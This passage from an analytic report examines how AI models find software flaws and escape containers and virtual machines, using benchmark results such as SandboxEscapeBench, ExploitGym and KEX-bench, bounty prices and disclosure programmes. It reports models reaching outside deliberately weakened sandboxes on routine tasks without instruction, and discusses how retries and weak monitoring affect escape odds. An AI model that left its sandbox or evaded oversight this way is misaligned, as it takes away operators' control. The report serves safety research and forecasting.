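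Rewards vary most for KVM escapes. In the same season, Pwn2Own offered $50,000 for one and Google offered $250,000. Nobody entered Pwn2Own's KVM category in May. Kim, who published two KVM escapes within the next two months, entered the Linux kernel category instead and earned $5,000. An empty category can therefore mean that researchers can earn more elsewhere. Docker and containerd also had no entries, although both have a long record of escapes.

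Google has also changed its own reward for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The top reward was $99,999 when Google announced kvmCTF in October 2023 and $250,000 when the program launched eight months later, but KVM had not become two and a half times harder to break in that time.

The lower rewards in the programme are more informative, because one buyer set them all at the same time for the same target. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) lists them:

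| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen part of the host's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading any chosen part of the host's memory | $50,000 |
| Writing to a limited part of the host's memory | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| Reading a limited part of the host's memory | $10,000 |

Google pays 12.5 times as much for a full KVM escape as for a crash. Someone who can crash the host has already found a real bug, so most of the top reward is for the extra work of exploitation and the greater harm an escape can do. Google doesn't say how much is for each, but the gaps between the rewards suggest that experts regard exploitation as a large part of the work of a KVM escape.

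Brokers who resell exploits to governments offer more than contests do. In March 2019 the broker Zerodium announced that it would pay up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V that worked reliably in the default configuration, more than three times Pwn2Own's ESXi prize and twice its Hyper-V prize. The higher price includes the value of secrecy, because a broker's customer expects to keep the flaw secret and use it for as long as it works, whereas a contest passes it to the vendor to be fixed. Zerodium's figure is an advertised maximum from more than seven years ago, and its actual payments are not public.

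Contests push prices in both directions. Pwn2Own contestants get three attempts of ten minutes each, so their exploits must be more reliable than a patient attacker would need. Only the first team to break a target receives the full prize. Childs reports that Bayet's ESXi escape earned $112,500 in 2025 because one of its two bugs matched an earlier entry. Contests can also pay less than the work costs because winners gain a reputation and their employers gain publicity. Bonuses make prizes even harder to compare. Nguyen's $200,000 prize in 2026 included $50,000 for also taking over a second guest on the same host.

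If AI makes escapes easier to find, published prices may be slow to change. Organisers set prizes in advance, and those for ESXi and Hyper-V were the same in 2026 as in 2025. The number of successful entries should rise sooner. Pwn2Own Berlin paid $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days in 2025 and $1,298,250 for 47 in 2026, so the average payment fell from about $38,500 to $27,600. Easier discovery would lower the average, but so would the AI products with small prizes that the organisers added in 2026. Two teams escaped ESXi in 2025 and one did in 2026, when Childs records that another team could not get its exploit working in time.

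### How much work an escape takes

There is little good evidence on how many hours of work an escape takes. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND published one of the few measurements of exploit development, using records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group. The median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days. But the exploits covered many kinds of software, and the figure excludes the time spent finding the flaw. It is close to the time McNamara spent verifying and demonstrating the four Leaky Vessels flaws, which was at most three weeks.

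For hypervisors, there are only indirect clues to how much work an escape takes. The timestamps Huntress found are three months apart, but they don't show how many people worked on the toolkit or when they started. Nguyen produced one ESXi escape for each of two annual contests, presumably alongside other work, and he may have needed only a small part of each year. His second escape targeted the same network adapter as his first, so he probably started with knowledge a newcomer would have to acquire. Kim's two KVM disclosures came about a month apart, but disclosure dates are weak evidence of when the research took place.

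Prices allow a rough check. A researcher working only for prize money breaks even at

*weeks of work = prize × chance of winning ÷ cost per week*

If an expert's time costs $5,000 a week and half of all projects end in a full prize, an ESXi escape that takes up to 15 weeks is worth attempting. For KVM, the limit is 25 weeks at Google's rate and five at Pwn2Own's. The assumed cost and chance of success matter as much as the prize. If one project in five succeeded, the ESXi limit would fall to six weeks.

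These clues suggest that an expert needs between a few weeks and half a year to escape a general-purpose hypervisor. At the same weekly cost, that is roughly $15,000 to $130,000 per success. This range is only an informed guess, and its upper end depends on the prizes it is meant to check. It probably also understates the true cost, because the public record consists almost entirely of successes. The team whose ESXi exploit failed on stage in 2026 had spent time on it too, and researchers who search for months and find nothing rarely publish how long they spent. Firecracker had no entries at Pwn2Own in 2026, and the evidence on it is too thin for even a guess like this.

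## Tests of AI models on known container weaknesses

In a controlled test, researchers can put an AI model in a container with a known weakness and count how often it gets out. These tests are the best evidence on the first two of the five events, in which an AI system uses a misconfiguration or a known vulnerability, but there are few of them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, counts six papers on escape and adversarial tests. One of the six, RedCode, measures whether an agent will run code that is known to be risky, not whether it can escape a container.

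### How SandboxEscapeBench works

UK AISI and the University of Oxford released Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* calls it the first benchmark to test container escapes systematically. In each of its 18 tasks, a model gets a command line inside a container and has to read one file on the host. The host is a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so a model that escapes the container still can't reach real systems. The model has to submit the file's text to succeed, so a false claim of success doesn't count.

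Eight tasks depend on configuration mistakes. The other ten depend on flaws with CVE numbers, including Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe, and the runc flaws of 2019 and January 2024. A security expert graded the tasks for difficulty from 1 to 5, expecting a professional to need less than ten minutes for a grade 1 task and one to two hours for a grade 5 task. Three tasks are grade 1, three are grade 2, seven are grade 3, two are grade 4 and three are grade 5. Two other experts graded the tasks separately, and the three grades for each task were never more than two apart.

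Each model attempts every task five times, for 90 runs in all. Five runs are too few to measure success on a single task precisely. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, based on the standard 95% interval.

### The first results and the revision

The developers first tested nine models, allowing 2.5 million tokens per run. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped in 40% of runs at grade 3 and in none at grades 4 and 5. Many runs cost about $1. Smaller and cheaper models did much worse, and GPT-5 nano escaped in about 10% of runs.

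A later revision added newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. The revision compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which the original paper had put at 49%.

In the full results, Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once (56%) and escaped in 44 of the 84 runs that have a result (52%). The original 49% would fit 44 successes out of all 90 planned runs, with interrupted runs counted as failures. However, the revised results include two successes at grade 5 that the first results lacked, so some of the underlying runs probably changed as well. Comparing the 49% with Mythos Preview's 100% would exaggerate the improvement, because the 49% is a share of runs and the 100% is a share of tasks.

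The table gives both measures and separates the two kinds of weakness. The percentages are shares of the runs that have a result.

| Model | Token limit | All runs | Runs with a misconfiguration | Runs with a known vulnerability | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | 60% | 0% | 6 of 18 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 49% | 98% | 10% | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 52% | 100% | 13% | 10 of 18 |
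| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 90% | 44% | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 100% | 38% | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 68% | 100% | 44% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 98% | 74% | 18 of 18 |

The best models of 2025 could already exploit almost all of the misconfigurations, so the first event has happened for ordinary containers. Nearly all the later improvement was in exploiting known vulnerabilities, which is the second event. Opus 4.5 could exploit two of the ten vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview could exploit all ten. Only Mythos Preview solved the task built on Dirty COW, in three of five runs.

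Part of the improvement since Opus 4.5 comes from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same limit, so comparing them is fairer. The success rate on known vulnerabilities was 38% for Opus 4.6 and 74% for Mythos Preview.

The expert's grades do not predict very well which tasks are hard for models. All four newer models solved at least one grade 5 task, but only Mythos Preview solved either of the grade 4 tasks, and it succeeded in three of ten runs. Another expert rated both of those tasks at grade 3. Both grade 4 tasks involve orchestration software, whereas two of the three grade 5 tasks use kernel flaws from 2017. One plausible explanation is that the models' training data includes a great deal about famous old kernel flaws.

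### Token budgets, crashes and retries

Success on the benchmark rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget:

*success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)*

Each tenfold increase in tokens therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. The developers measured this by counting how many runs would have succeeded if they had stopped every run at a given token count. The pattern holds for the average over many tasks, but a single task can behave quite differently. On one task, nearly all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that a model needs to do a minimum amount of work and that shorter attempts are wasted. On another, successes came at widely varying token counts, so several short attempts may be a better use of tokens than one long attempt. A failure at 100,000 tokens is weak evidence of how the same model would perform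 with a million.

On the easier tasks, the newer models followed the line until they reached 100%. On the harder tasks they levelled off below that, which the developers attribute largely to crashes rather than a limit on ability. Models sometimes broke their own sandbox while trying to exploit it and could then do nothing more. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, in 20 of Opus 4.6's 31, in 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and in 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The crash usually came about a tenth of the way through the run, so a larger budget could not have helped. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in a separate test on a simulated company network, the model was still making progress at 100 million tokens.

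Crashes still count as real failures. An exploit that brings down the machine is unreliable, and making exploits reliable is part of the cost of exploitation. A crash would also alert the operator. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

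Mythos Preview solved one of the grade 4 tasks in one run out of five. At that rate, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of an escape. Someone who rents containers from a cloud company can make ten attempts on ten machines. An agent confined to one container on a monitored server may get only one attempt, so the success rate per run is a better guide to its chance of escaping.

### Recognising a weakness and exploiting it

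The developers also tested which step limited the models. They told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what kind of weakness each task contained, or gave them its CVE number, and compared the results with the unaided runs.

Below 100,000 tokens, the hints made both models much faster, which suggests that the main difficulty early in a run was identifying the weakness. Above that level, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks and greatly reduced the tokens it needed, but GPT-5 did about as well as it had without them. The developers suspect that the hints cut short GPT-5's exploration of its surroundings, which had helped it later in unaided runs. A simpler explanation is that, with enough tokens, GPT-5 could already identify the weaknesses it was able to exploit, and it failed on the rest because it couldn't exploit them.

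The experiment separates finding a flaw from exploiting it only in a limited sense. An unaided model in this benchmark has to recognise which of many published weaknesses is present, which can be much easier than discovering a flaw that nobody has described. The results therefore don't show how the effort behind a zero-day divides between discovery and exploitation.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, gave models a more substantial hint. Their benchmark, KEX-bench, uses known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Models have to produce one building block of an exploit, such as reading protected memory, not a complete attack. Every model received a description of the flaw and the official fix, and in half of the trials it also received a working demonstration. Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks without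 the demonstration and 23 with it. On Windows, it solved 1 of 20 tasks without the demonstration and 8 with it.

In the unaided trials, models often crashed the kernel but could not turn the crash into controlled access. Public demonstrations therefore matter a good deal for the second event, because they make a known vulnerability easier to exploit.

KEX-bench also shows that a single run can understate how many tasks a model can solve. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the demonstrations and ran it five times on the 25 Linux tasks. It solved 41% of the tasks per run on average, but solved 21 of them (84%) at least once.

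### Known flaws in the Linux kernel

Anthropic ran a larger test on the kernel alone, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 memory errors reported in Linux in 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 it judged exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user administrative rights. More than half of the attempts succeeded, without human help after the first instruction. One of the more complex exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

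That is fast compared with RAND's median of 22 days for a human exploit developer. At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for an expert's time, 22 days would cost about $16,000. If each of the 40 attempts had cost $2,000, which is only a guess, each success would have cost less than $4,000.

There are two reasons to discount the result. The two exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail need a network permission that most hardened machines don't grant. They also acknowledge that in a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the flaw, so some successes may come more from memory than from skill. But they believe memory does not explain the exploits they describe, because the model has written similarly sophisticated ones for unpublished flaws.

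An independent benchmark gives much lower numbers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 known flaws, 193 of them in the Linux kernel. University researchers designed it, though staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to run it. The kernel tasks resemble container escapes, because the model starts inside a sandbox and has to take control of the kernel to read data outside it. With standard defences switched off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited 12 of the 193 kernel flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 22. No other model exploited more than one. When the researchers switched the defences on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 3 and GPT-5.5 on 8.

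| Test | What the model receives | What it has to achieve | Limit per attempt | Best results on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | List of flaws and their fixes | Administrative rights | None given | Mythos Preview: over half of 40, chosen from 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | Description and an input that triggers the flaw | Control of the kernel from inside a sandbox | 2 hours | GPT-5.5: 22 of 193, or 8 with defences on |
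| Jang and colleagues | Description and fix | One building block of an exploit | 200 tool calls | Opus 4.6: 14 of 25 |

Several differences between the tests help explain the gap. Anthropic's model chose its own targets, while ExploitGym required an attempt on every flaw, including some that may be impossible to exploit. Anthropic also let the model combine the listed flaw with others, but ExploitGym counted a success only if the model used the flaw it was given. Across the whole benchmark, Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. More time also helped Mythos Preview, which kept adding successes well past the two-hour mark in a longer trial with a six-hour limit, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped improving after 30 minutes.

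Anthropic's figure better fits an attacker who can choose among many unpatched flaws, while ExploitGym's better fits one who has to use a particular flaw. An attacker's chances therefore depend on how many patches are missing. GPT-5.5 exploited about 4% of the kernel flaws with defences on. If the same odds applied independently to each serious flaw, a machine missing one fix would be fairly safe from a two-hour attempt, but one missing 20 would have a 57% chance of having at least one flaw the model could exploit.

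GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym cost $34.55 on average, including failures, or about $260 per working exploit across the whole benchmark. If attempts on kernel flaws cost the same on average, each working kernel exploit would cost about $300 with defences off and $830 with them on. These figures exclude the cost of finding the flaw and producing the input that triggers it.

### Why a newer model can score lower

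GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of its SandboxEscapeBench runs, about half GPT-5's rate. The benchmark's developers suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but they can't check this without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

The transcripts suggest that GPT-5.2's score also depended on its willingness to do the tasks. In a sample of one run per task, it refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start and gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failures. About 46% of all its runs included language that resembled a refusal, often a request for proof that the test was authorised. Opus 4.5, by contrast, kept trying until it ran out of tokens. GPT-5.2's ability may therefore be considerably higher than its score indicates.

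Wang and colleagues found a similar drop between two Claude models, from 15 exploited flaws with Opus 4.6 to 7 with the newer Opus 4.7. The newer model often stopped early because it had classified a flaw as not exploitable. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if an attacker could change the instructions or retrain the model to be more persistent. Refusals and filters still matter when a company controls access to its models. GPT-5.5 exploited no flaws when the researchers turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on.

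All these tests instruct the model to attack. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, examined whether models would leave their sandbox without such an instruction. The models were given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%. Because the sandboxes were deliberately weakened, the rates measure how often models use an available way out, not how well they can break out of a properly secured sandbox.

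### Why these tests can't settle the harder events

Every SandboxEscapeBench task contains a planted weakness, and the model is told to look for one. A real system that is patched and correctly configured may have no flaw the model can reach, so an attacker has to decide how long to search without knowing whether there is anything to find. The benchmark doesn't test that. AISI notes that every successful escape in the first results used something already public. It keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which should reduce the risk that models have seen the answers, but private tasks with planted weaknesses would still not measure the search for a zero-day. Mythos Preview's discoveries of new flaws are better evidence on that.

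The tasks are also short. The hardest would take an expert an hour or two, while the public record suggests that escaping a general-purpose hypervisor takes weeks or months. A model with a time horizon of a few hours can score 100% on the benchmark. Mythos Preview has now solved every task, so the benchmark can't measure how much further newer models' abilities extend, though it can still measure whether they escape more reliably.

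Most of the test environments have no defenders. SandboxEscapeBench has very little monitoring, and AISI says its simulated networks do not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Defenders matter even for the second event, because an operator who notices the first crash could shut down the container before a second attempt. On the other hand, SandboxEscapeBench used fairly simple agents, and its paper expects that better tools or persistent memory could raise the scores.

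The benchmark does not test hypervisor escapes. The file that a model has to read is on the virtual machine that hosts the container, so a model can complete the task without needing to attack the hypervisor. The lack of reported hypervisor escapes in these runs is therefore not evidence that the models could not find one.

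## Measurements of AI finding new software flaws

Most evidence on how AI systems find zero-days comes from general software such as browsers, video tools and operating systems. It shows how well the systems search and what a search costs, but few of the flaws they find would help an attacker escape a container or virtual machine.

### The first discoveries

In October 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by two Google research teams, found a memory error in SQLite, a database program that runs on nearly every phone. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory error in widely used software. The researchers had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. Google did not publish the number of failed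 attempts or the cost, so this case shows that an AI agent can find such flaws but not how often it succeeds.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a larger test in August 2025, the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. Besides flaws DARPA had planted, they found 18 real zero-days, or one for every 3 million lines. The average cost was about $152 per task.

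CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that scores rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. These scores measure how well models reproduce flaws that have been described to them, though Anthropic calls this finding vulnerabilities. The 34 previously unknown flaws that the benchmark's developers found during their work are better evidence of discovery.

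### How Mythos Preview searched

In early 2026 Carlini and colleagues searched for zero-days with Claude Mythos Preview, using a simple procedure. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and either wrote a report with a demonstration or concluded there was nothing to report. A final copy filtered out real but trivial bugs. Humans did not help with the search, but they checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

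The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash the machine. Another had been in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, for 16 years. The researchers did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system (CVE-2026-4747) was much more serious because it gave a remote attacker full control of any machine running a certain file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found and exploited it by itself within several hours.

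### What a discovery costs

The OpenBSD search is the best-documented example of what a discovery costs. The researchers ran their procedure about 1,000 times for a total of under $20,000, and the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. The lower figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Someone who wants the flaw has to pay for the failed runs too:

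*expected cost of a discovery = cost per run ÷ chance that a run succeeds*

If runs cost $20 on average and one in 1,000 succeeds, the expected cost of finding a flaw is $20,000. The $50 cost of the successful run excludes the failed runs.

The same $20,000 also paid for several dozen lesser findings. An attacker who wants to escape needs a particular kind of flaw, so the cost per useful flaw is closer to the full $20,000 than to the average cost per finding, which would be about $500 if there were 40. Even $20,000 is too low, because it excludes the cost of the staff who ran the search and checked the reports. The OpenBSD flaw also only crashes a machine, so an attacker who wanted control would need to find a more serious flaw.

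One success is also a weak basis for a rate. The standard 95% interval puts the expected cost of a similar find between about $3,600 and $790,000. Carlini and colleagues chose to describe the OpenBSD search because it had gone well. Their FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000, which suggests that costs in the tens of thousands of dollars or less are typical for well-tested software, but this example has the same selection problem.

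### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public at first. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, it gave access to about 50 partners that maintain important software and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Outsiders cannot check most of these findings because companies often fix their own software without announcing the flaws.

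The open-source results are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's first figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
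| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two rows on human review are not quite comparable because the May figures cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical.

The first row counts candidates rather than flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined only 17% of the candidates by November. They prioritized findings that looked serious, so the 94.2% can't be applied to the rest. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, 3,225 (63%) had not gone through this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

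The 94.2% also includes real bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. This is a reasonable way to measure whether the model reads code correctly, but it overstates how many of the flaws are new and useful.

### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's comparable programme, launched in June with the security company Trail of Bits, relies much more on people (*Patch the Planet*, 2026). A security engineer spends a week on each project, using models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to find flaws and write patches. Trail of Bits engineers check every security issue by hand before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI says this is necessary because its models produce "a high volume of false positives", but it gives no rate.

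According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week produced hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues across 19 projects. The programme's total has since reached 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Trail of Bits has written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers have accepted 472, or 23% of the reported issues. The figure for Project Glasswing is 12%. Patch the Planet's rate is probably higher in large part because its engineers write the patches themselves.

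HackerOne's *Patch the Planet* says that OpenAI funds the programme. The programme's total cost is unknown. As a rough estimate of the labour, one week of an expert's time on each of 72 codebases would cost $360,000 at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier, or about $175 per reported issue. The true cost is probably higher, because several engineers worked full-time on the first projects and the estimate excludes the cost of running the models. Even so, checking and patching may cost as much as the search.

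### Real mistakes that are not vulnerabilities

The best outside evidence on false reports comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the outcomes of the reports he receives. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of code that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about 20 other bugs, almost all real.

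A second scan gave a larger sample. In November curl received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

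By this count, 91% of the reports identified a real mistake, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Much of the disagreement over false reports is about which of these percentages matters. For forecasting escapes, the 11% matters, because a mistake that an attacker cannot use does not reduce the security margin. It is probably somewhat low as a general estimate, since curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability and Claude had rated 44 of the 45 reports as low severity.

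False reports are rarest for memory errors, because standard testing tools can detect these errors automatically when a program runs. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the earlier model Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were real. No such tool exists for logic flaws, where the program does something its designers did not intend but breaks no rule of the programming language. The runc flaws of 2025 were logic flaws, whereas many hypervisor flaws are memory errors. An AI system searching a container runtime may therefore waste more effort on false leads than one searching QEMU. But an attacker can discard a false lead by trying it on a test machine, so false reports are less of a burden to attackers than to volunteers who have to answer each one.

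### Disagreement over severity

Claude's severity ratings looked less accurate as more people checked them. In April, contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that severity for 1,094 (62%). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, then compared the model's ratings with the maintainers'. Among findings that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

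Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they are not entirely neutral, because a high rating obliges them to act quickly. They may also rate a flaw in isolation, as runc's maintainers do. Probably somewhat more than half of the flaws the model calls serious are serious. If the reviewers' 62% holds for all 6,202 findings the model had rated high or critical by May, it found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in a few months of searching.

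### Selective announcements and easy targets

AI companies choose which discoveries to announce. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withheld details, that almost none of the flaws had patches, and that Mythos Preview is not better than other models at finding them. Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial remedy, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it did not invent or alter the finding. The fingerprints don't stop a company from highlighting its best results.

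VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the most detailed case against the project. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, could attribute 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of attacks using only two. It also counted 217 fixes and 1,654 duplicates. Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they look. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 fixes include only findings marked "fixed" in the public ledger, while the dashboard counts 629 patches. Most of the duplicates seem to be bugs that Claude found twice, which inflates the number of candidates, but the bugs are still real. Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, whoever finds them, so the scarcity of attacks is weak evidence of how well the model searches.

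Tests on a fixed list of targets are less prone to selection bias because they count failures too. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades and reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in Firefox 148, though the effort may have differed.

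Stenberg's evidence casts some doubt on the claim that Mythos Preview is unusual. He concluded in May that it was not significantly better than the AI tools curl had already used, though those tools had already found the easier bugs. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that one of them, from the company Aisle, has led to the publication of 35 curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found. If several companies' tools can find such flaws, restricting access to one model will delay attackers less.

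The same record is the best evidence that AI can find many flaws in well-tested software, not only in neglected software. curl is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. It had published 188 CVEs in its whole history by May 2026, yet its developers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November. Stenberg credits AI tools with much of the recent increase in good reports, but most of the flaws are minor. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions in recent years below high severity. Mythos Preview also found nothing in curl's most heavily used code. Serious flaws in such code therefore seem to be much rarer than minor ones elsewhere in the program.

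One case also suggests that AI can find flaws that professionals value. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 helped identify a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, which suggests that several contestants had independently built their exploits on the same flaw.

### From a count of flaws to a count of escapes

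A flaw leads to an escape only if code inside the boundary can reach it, an attacker can exploit it, and the exploit works reliably enough to be useful. For a single-flaw escape, the relationship is roughly:

*escapes = flaws × share reachable × share exploitable × share reliable*

Most of the flaws found in these programmes would not help an AI system escape, because they are not in the software that isolates it from the host. An agent that takes over FFmpeg inside its own container, for example, gains no access outside it. Of the about 95 public CVEs listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November, only four were in software that separates Linux workloads from their host (two in the kernel, one in runc and one in Firecracker). The small share partly reflects where Anthropic chose to search. An attacker seeking an escape would search only the isolation layers, and would still have to check that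 the container's filter or the virtual machine's configuration left the faulty code reachable.

Many reachable flaws are not exploitable. OpenAI's researchers confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD and produced demonstration exploits for seven of them, which would give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. In Linux, GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of issues and produced 24 such exploits. If isolation software made up the same share of 1,000 published flaws as it does of Anthropic's CVEs, it would account for about 42 of them. At the FreeBSD ratio, about nine of those would have a working exploit. This is only an illustration, because the two ratios come from different companies and different software, but it shows why tens of thousands of candidate flaws do not imply thousands of escapes.

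Success also depends on the kind of attack. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them. It succeeded with attacks by a user already on the machine, whose position is closer to that of an agent in a container. It also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor but could not build a working exploit for it.

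Models have also improved fastest at this step. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same Firefox flaws and several hundred attempts each. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the ability to develop exploits concerned them most in testing, more than the ability to find complex flaws. A conversion rate measured in early 2026 may therefore already be too low for newer models.

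Counts of discoveries contain almost no information about how reliably exploits work, because an exploit needs to work only once to prove that a flaw is serious.

Chaining flaws can get an attacker past a second boundary, and it also makes minor flaws useful. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four Linux flaws to gain full control of a machine, when a single flaw would often have been of little use. A severity rating for each flaw alone can miss this, so a count of critical flaws may leave out some that an attacker needs for an escape.

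## Container and virtual machine escapes found by AI

In 2026, AI systems helped produce working escapes from ordinary containers, general-purpose virtual machines and microVMs. The human share of the work varied widely. One result that its author counted as an escape was only a crash. The table lists the main public cases by date of publication.

| Case | Published | Target | Furthest result | Human share of the work |
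|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53024 | July 2025 | VirtualBox | Flaw found | Unclear |
| Unnamed flaw | April 2026 | A virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language | Flaw found, exploit failed | Setting the task, checking the result |
| Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) | April 2026 | Shared Linux kernel | Working escape | Choosing the code to search; share of the exploit unclear |
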